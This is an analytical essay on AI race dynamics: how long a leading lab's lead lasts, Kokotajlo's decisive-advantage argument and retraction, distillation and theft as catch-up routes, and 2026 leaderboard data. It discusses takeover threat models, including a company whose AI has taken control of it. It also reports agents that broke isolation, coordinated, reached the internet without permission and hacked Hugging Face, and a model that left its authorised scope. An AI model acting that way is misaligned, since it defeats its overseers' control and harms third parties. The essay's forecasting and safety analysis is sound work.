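The formula for r = 0.5 gives infinite capability after about 22 months, so something must stop the growth before then. Suppose progress ends at a capability of 100. The leader gets there after about 20 months, when the rival is at 7, and the gap peaks at 14 to 1. Six months later the rival also reaches 100 and the gap is gone. The leader is more than ten times ahead for only about eight weeks. With a higher ceiling, the gap would peak higher but still close six months after the leader stopped improving.

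The lead time itself grows only if the two projects stop following the same path. This can happen if the leader gains resources that its rival lacks. If extra chips make its research 20% faster than the rival's for a year, its lead grows by about 2.4 months. But resources don't guarantee a longer lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary advantage in AI becomes permanent. It points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China but no durable lead in capability.

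The other way for the leader to extend its lead is to withhold its own results while continuing to use other people's. If both projects publish everything, the rival can copy the leader's discoveries and the lead shrinks. If neither publishes, the lead stays at six months.

### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He rejected the conclusion people often draw from it, that no single project could dominate because others would always be close behind and could unite against it. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it tried.

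He began with military history, imagining that countries had Elo ratings, the chess ratings in which a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of about 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because navies had begun to build iron-hulled steamships. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of that 30-year lead is three years to about four months.

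Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his examples concern battles more than conquest: a fleet that can sink every older ship still can't occupy a continent. But his claim that faster progress makes a given lead more valuable doesn't depend on the details of those examples, and the table above illustrates it too.

He then asked how a project might get so far ahead when the rest of the world combined discovers far more than it does. In his toy model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard each discovery, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. For example, suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 private ones, and ten rivals have 60 each. Together the rivals know 1,600 ideas, but each can use only 1,060, while the leader can use 1,100. The leader can therefore stay ahead of every rival without discovering more than all of them combined.

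The model leaves out leaks, theft and the need for money. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, since they would still depend largely on people and institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. He also thought investors or a wealthy parent company could support a project for years without sales. Google's parent company did this with DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time.

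A laboratory that hoards its models, though, has less to spend on research because it sells nothing. In the last example of the previous section, revenue from a new model sped up a laboratory's research by about 10%, which adds a little over a month of progress in a year. The laboratory would do better to keep the model private if rivals could save three months' work by studying it, but to sell it if they could save only two weeks' work.

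England tried by law to keep the inventions of the early Industrial Revolution to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could do better, since far more leaks from an entire economy than from one company. He imagined that leading companies would "go quiet" and that spying and sales would cut a one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, they equal only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his own standard of 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

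### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hoards everything, he explained, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but the car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed.

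Realistically, a project gets most of its ideas from public research. Kokotajlo supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use. In the car analogy, most of the acceleration then comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead as measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the 300 in under four months. The leader would need 3,000 private ideas to keep a three-year lead. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead during such an acceleration is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

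In the derivation above, the lead time stayed at six months because each project's speed depended on its own capability, so the rival sped up six months after the leader did. When the acceleration comes from outside the projects, both speed up on the same day. In the steady case, a tenfold increase in both projects' growth rates would leave the leader 1.7 times ahead but cut the lead time from six months to 18 days.

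One reader of the review thought the essay's main claim survived with different timings. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still end with one project able to dominate. But he thought his main argument for this had been overturned and now led to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to dominate. Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better way to set up the problem. In the example, the leader still has its 300 extra ideas after everyone speeds up. If its power comes from those ideas, the speedup only leaves it less time to use them.

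He still thought that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during and after the Industrial Revolution, and that technological leads of four months to three years are reasonably common. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. The corrected argument therefore depends on how much of the field's progress happens inside the leading project. A payoff threshold could raise that share quickly if only the leader had crossed it, but the leader's lead time will still tend to shrink if its new systems mostly build on public research.

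### When rivals share and the leader doesn't

A leader that hoards can also lose what it would have gained from other projects' work. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several projects that learn from one another, which can reinforce each other just as the loops through software and chips do. If each of three projects has a reproduction number of 0.6, and an improvement at one also leads to 0.3 of an improvement at each of the other two, the group's number is 1.2. The group's progress then amplifies itself, although no project's would alone.

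Burtsev compares three imaginary ways of organising AI research. In the table, the delay is how long an improvement takes to feed back into research, and the last two columns refer to the first project to reach each milestone.

| Scenario | Reproduction number of each project alone | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Exactly 1 for the leader, lower for the others | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
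| Open network | Below 1 for all | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | Below 1 for all | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The gap between the closed laboratories grows gradually as small differences in their internal feedback add up over many cycles. The leader doesn't suddenly pull ahead, even though it is right at the point where progress sustains itself and all its rivals are below that point. The open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time, even though its members put in less effort and wait longer for each improvement to take effect.

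Burtsev chose all these values for illustration. He placed AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence 80% of the way there, and he decided how strongly the open projects help one another. If they helped one another much less, the closed laboratories would win. The scenarios show only that a group of individually weaker projects could outpace a stronger one working alone.

A leader could read what the open network publishes and publish nothing itself. To prevent this, its rivals would have to share their research only with one another. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That objection would be much weaker if AI systems did most of the research, because their discoveries would already be in files that rivals could exchange.

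### A leading company in detail

Kokotajlo returned to the subject with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario told almost month by month. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research, and the scenario gives a multiplier for how much faster they make its algorithmic progress.

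| Date in the scenario | Newest system | Progress in algorithms compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times as fast |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times as fast |

The multipliers already include the time that experiments take. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million programmers. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. In the scenario, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast.

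In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public but withholds Agent-2, partly because it is dangerous and partly to concentrate on internal research. A month later, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, copying it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. Before the theft, China's leading company, DeepCent, was about six months behind. The theft cuts its lag in models to about a month but doesn't give it OpenBrain's chips. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent has to work hard to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

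The scenario therefore includes both things that can preserve or lengthen a lead, extra resources and secrecy, and shows how a single theft could undo much of the secrecy. The writers also don't expect extreme speed to last. They say that if ordinary research would reach hard limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind would then find the leader already stuck at those limits.

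*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) finds that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. AI contributed less to research than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated its contribution at the outset. In early 2026, they also judged the race to be much closer than they had predicted, with zero to two months between the top American companies.

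That correction has a large effect on the gap. In the accelerating case at the start of this section, a six-month lead produces a gap of 69 to one after a year and nine months, while a one-month lead produces a gap of about five to one. Even if the scenario's account of feedback is right, OpenBrain could fail to dominate because no project starts far enough ahead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also become dominant by growing until everyone else is economically insignificant, without a war or a secret weapon. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is eight times larger stays eight times larger. Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do all work, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output,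 so larger economies grow at faster rates.

His formula is equivalent to setting r at 1 in the equation for capability. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other have 60% and 40% of world output. When the larger has grown tenfold, it has 86% of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%, and the smaller bloc has only tripled.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade behave more like one large economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading and still outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks that is possible, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would hurt the country that did it, because no country can make advanced chips by itself, but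 he thinks a country might accept a few bad months for lasting dominance.

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the most convincing. The leader must invent each technology, while others can study the product, hire people who know how it works or steal the design. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems' expertise to factories abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

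A reply in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research. No person would know the secrets, no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems, and preventing those systems from leaking would be easy. The last claim looks too optimistic, because a laboratory can't count on its agents to keep its secrets if it can't keep them isolated from each other. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

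Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined before another company caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimated elsewhere that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that the doubling might be much faster after a burst of progress in AI software, and a company with a lead of only a few months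 would need it to be.

### From a research lead to power

A capability gap gives the leader power over others only if the leader turns its better AI systems into weapons, wealth or political influence before its rivals catch up.

A short lead is most useful for cyberattacks, which require little physical work. Chan, Winter and colleagues give them as an example of how a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Most other weapons take longer. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to develop and deploy, half spent thinking and half testing and building. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the weapon would still take two and a half years, five times as long as a six-month lead. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could prevent even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological development, and that AI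 could improve cyber defences as quickly as attacks.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the fullest case that a research lead need not become a decisive advantage. It argues that dominance depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor, not on reaching a particular level of capability. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's systems, but it might not defeat one whose systems were only slightly less advanced. The leader may have to be so far ahead that it can undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

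Nuclear deterrence sets a very high payoff threshold. If a rival has 200 deliverable nuclear warheads, a leader able to stop 95% of them still faces ten. Raising the interception rate from 50% to 95% might take remarkable technology yet change little about what the leader dares to do, while stopping the last few per cent would change a great deal. The leader would also need to be confident that its defence worked without having tested it in a real war.

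Within a country, a company may need much less. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the government through lobbying and activism, with help from AI, rather than by fighting the American army. He usually assumes that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly warn that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. The company would have an advantage over officials who may have no comparable system, but a rival laboratory could reduce that advantage by selling them one.

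An obvious lead can also provoke a reaction. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that rivals who expect a decisive gap might threaten or attack the leader before the gap opens, and a government might take over a company for the same reason. Secrecy would help the leader avoid this, but the leader can't use its advantage on a large scale and keep it secret. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the leader would be more than ten times ahead for about eight weeks, and would have to act in that time on the advice of systems it had just built.

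## How quickly do rivals catch up?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. By June 2026 first place had changed hands 17 times, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so seven weeks of progress is about two points.

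These figures slightly overstate how quickly rivals overtook one another. The median is per model, so a new spell at the top begins even when a company replaces its own leading model. In one edition of Epoch AI's scores, four successive OpenAI models hold first place from December 2025 to June 2026. In another edition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first for two weeks midway through that period. Its lead is less than one point, while the uncertainty range for each leading model's score spans about ten points, so some of the 17 changes may be noise.

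The lead has changed again since June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it held first place for 67 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 and Astra at 169. The five-point gap equals more than four months of progress at the usual rate. They note that this is above the earlier trend, but that it is a single data point.

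Google released its new flagship the next day and OpenAI followed on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cut Fable 5.2's lead over OpenAI's best model from about eight points to about three, according to the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The overall leader may also trail in the skills that matter most for AI research. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics when it took first place in September. But in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it a score of 164 on software engineering, three points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

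### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer control who uses it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average. It estimated the gap at four months, or eight points, for the first months of 2026.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and a forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI's four-month figure is a backward-looking gap. If open-weight models gain 14 points a year, they will need almost seven months to make up the same eight points. The frontier gained those points faster because it was improving unusually quickly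 in early 2026.

Both numbers may be too low, because Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. Still, the best of these models are useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

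In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and against assuming that open-weight models will match the big jumps in cyber capability of April 2026 as quickly.

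That caution seems to have been justified. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber capability. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has widened, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

| Followers and measure | Date of estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | 3 |
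| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight models, AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A follower can be close on some capabilities and far behind on others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder reports that AISI and its American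 counterpart tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found it far behind the American leaders.

### Six ways to catch up

A rival can catch up by learning the leader's methods or by acquiring the capabilities those methods produced. The difference matters for a payoff threshold because a laboratory that learns a method can keep improving on it, while one that copies only a finished capability will have to copy again when the leader advances.

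**Independent discovery** gives the rival a method. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about a tenth of the computation used for OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. OpenAI had not explained how to build a reasoning model, but it had shown that one was possible, so other laboratories knew what to work on. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first.

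Rivals also learn methods from **published papers**. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, so its discovery became available to larger laboratories as well as smaller ones. Epoch AI doubts that published ideas do much to close a gap, because the leader can read them too. Published ideas close the gap mainly when the leader publishes them and the follower has more to learn.

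**Staff who move** bring methods, including knowledge of what failed, which papers often leave out. In 2025 Meta hired heavily from its rivals for its new Superintelligence Labs. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI had the previous December, which put Meta about four months behind. Meta also had a great deal of compute, and nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the new staff. Researchers move in both directions, and the richest laboratories can outbid the rest.

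**Training on the leader's outputs**, often called distillation, passes on a finished capability. The rival asks the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times.

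Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a laboratory's compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times. It also doubts that distillation can replace the large-scale trial and error through which models learn to reason in many settings, so a copying laboratory must still learn to do that training itself.

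Kimi K3 may be an example of these limits. A rival that distills the leader's model can't copy answers the model refuses to give, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does so much worse on cyberattacks than on general benchmarks.

Theft can give a rival either a finished model or the methods for building one. A thief with stolen weights can run the model without knowing how to build the next one, while stolen code, plans or conversations contain methods. In October 2026 OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. Such a bug would be more likely to collect plans and methods than a model's weights.

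**Renting the leader's model** lets a rival use a capability for as long as the leader allows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the maker of Devin, a coding agent, was adding Astra to its product on the day the model launched. This is the fastest of the six channels and the one that could most weaken a payoff threshold. If North sold access to the system that doubled its research output, South could double its own output the next day. OpenAI already sells a model that might help in this way. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

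OpenAI has also strengthened its protection against distillation, which suggests that it wants customers to use its models without being able to copy them. A leader worried about competitors renting its models could go further and stop selling to them, though it would lose some revenue and might have trouble identifying which customers are competitors.

Even a rival that learned everything at once would need time to use it. Epoch AI says the training run needed to put a new method into a model could plausibly take three months. Working out which reports and rumours are correct takes longer still. These delays help explain why followers stay several months behind even when information spreads in days.

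### The falling cost of a known capability

A follower can usually reach a given level with less computation than the leader needed. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out eight and a half months later and scored within half a point of it, with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh as many. At that pace, the computation needed to reach a given level would fall about 15-fold in a year.

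Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, like the one used earlier to calculate whether progress can sustain itself, are often much lower, at about threefold a year. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a rate, and the figure from this pair is probably too high. The developers may have tuned V4-Pro to the benchmarks. If they trained it partly on answers from other companies' models, the estimate also leaves out the computation that went into those models. Still, catching up plausibly takes less computation than leading, since the follower can copy the leader and doesn't have to repeat its failed experiments.

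A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs about two years to match today's best model if the necessary computation falls threefold a year, or ten months if it falls 15-fold. The leader will have advanced further by then, so a fast fall in the computation required limits how long the leader alone has any particular capability, but it does not let the follower overtake.

Running a capable model also gets cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, matched GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' index for about 15% of the cost per task, less than 11 weeks after Astra's launch. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If a payoff threshold lay exactly at Astra's level, a laboratory that crossed it 11 weeks late with a model as cheap as Sol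 could run almost seven times as many automated researchers for the same money as the first laboratory could at the start. The first laboratory would probably have found similar savings by then, but it would have had far fewer automated researchers while it was alone past the threshold than it had later.

### What public scores miss

All these comparisons use release dates, but laboratories can use a model before they release it. Suppose North keeps each new model to itself for four months and South for one. If they release equally good models on the same day, they appear tied, although North had its model three months before South did. If both wait equally long, release dates give the right lead, but outsiders can see it only after the delay.

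Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case of early private use. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme had been using it before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

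A laboratory can be seven months ahead of a trend without being seven months ahead of its nearest rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI credits the two models with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. So at least two laboratories moved far above the trend at almost the same time, and outsiders learned of both within weeks.

OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is available only to approved security customers and found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Anthropic similarly offers Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified.

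Such restrictions can hide a large lead in a dangerous skill and keep rivals from copying it through distillation, but they don't keep the skill exclusive for long. In tests that Epoch AI published in October, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which should be easier than finding unknown flaws. The restrictions also matter little for a lead in AI research, because the same companies sell their best coding models to almost anyone.

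OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is a more interesting case because rivals could neither rent it nor train on its answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the model had produced, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By 26 November, thezvi was reporting in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Google was producing proofs too.

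If those reports are accurate, at least one rival showed comparable ability about seven weeks after OpenAI published, which is roughly how long the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Independent work seems the most likely explanation. The public can't tell how long each company had its model before announcing anything. OpenAI might have been six months ahead in the spring, or Anthropic might have been equally capable all along and slower to publish.

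The same uncertainty applies to models that do AI research. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally as well as releasing it, and assessing released models cannot show whether a better internal system had passed the self-improvement threshold earlier. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that an outside group had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008. This was two days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may or may not have been the same model. More than one laboratory has unreleased models, so these models make every lead harder to measure but do not always make the leader's advantage larger.

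### When leaders stopped

Both leading companies halted some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

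These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a while during a close race. They don't show that it would stop for a year, or when a rival was about to cross a threshold.

It is harder to say whether rivals gained from the pauses. OpenAI still took first place on 3 September, after the August pause. After the September pause, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index before OpenAI released a successor. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it might have kept its lead longer.

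But the pause can explain only part of the gap. About seven and a half weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. At the usual 14 points a year, a laboratory that made no progress for that long would fall two points behind on Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly did make progress, since its next model was a substantial improvement. Anthropic had also interrupted some of its own training in the summer, which complicates the comparison.

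A few weeks is a plausible upper estimate of what rivals gained, and the public record can't rule out that they gained nothing.

### Research that outruns the leaks

We would expect delays of several months and frequent changes of leader if methods spread about as fast as laboratories discover them. Automated research could upset that balance. Suppose North makes ten discoveries a month that it keeps secret, and each month one-sixth of its secrets reach South. North's stock of secrets settles at 60, where ten leak each month and ten new ones replace them. If automation triples North's discoveries to 30 a month and the share that leaks stays the same, the stock grows to about 140 after six months and eventually approaches 180. If the share that leaks each month also rises from one-sixth to half, the stock stays at 60.

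Leaks that depend on people would probably not keep up with the leader's research, as Kokotajlo expected. A leader that kept its best system to itself would also prevent rivals from renting or distilling it. Rivals would then depend on theft and their own discoveries, which would come more slowly until they automated their research too.

Training time would also matter more. Suppose a rival normally needs three months to work out the leader's method and another three to train a model with it. If the leader gains 14 points a year, that six-month delay puts the rival seven points behind. If the leader's progress triples and the rival's delay stays the same, the gap is 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released almost 16 months later. If the rival's own AI systems cut the time needed to work out the method to one month, the delay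 falls to four months and the gap to 14 points. The leader also has to wait for its training runs, which is one reason its progress might not triple.

In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from using AI for AI research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Linford has since reported that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled. That report is second-hand, and OpenAI does not seem to be falling behind, given its quick response to Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's index should soon make the claim easy to check. If Anthropic were gaining 28 points a year and its rivals 14, a five-point lead would grow to 12 points in six months, which is more than the roughly ten-point range of uncertainty around a single score.
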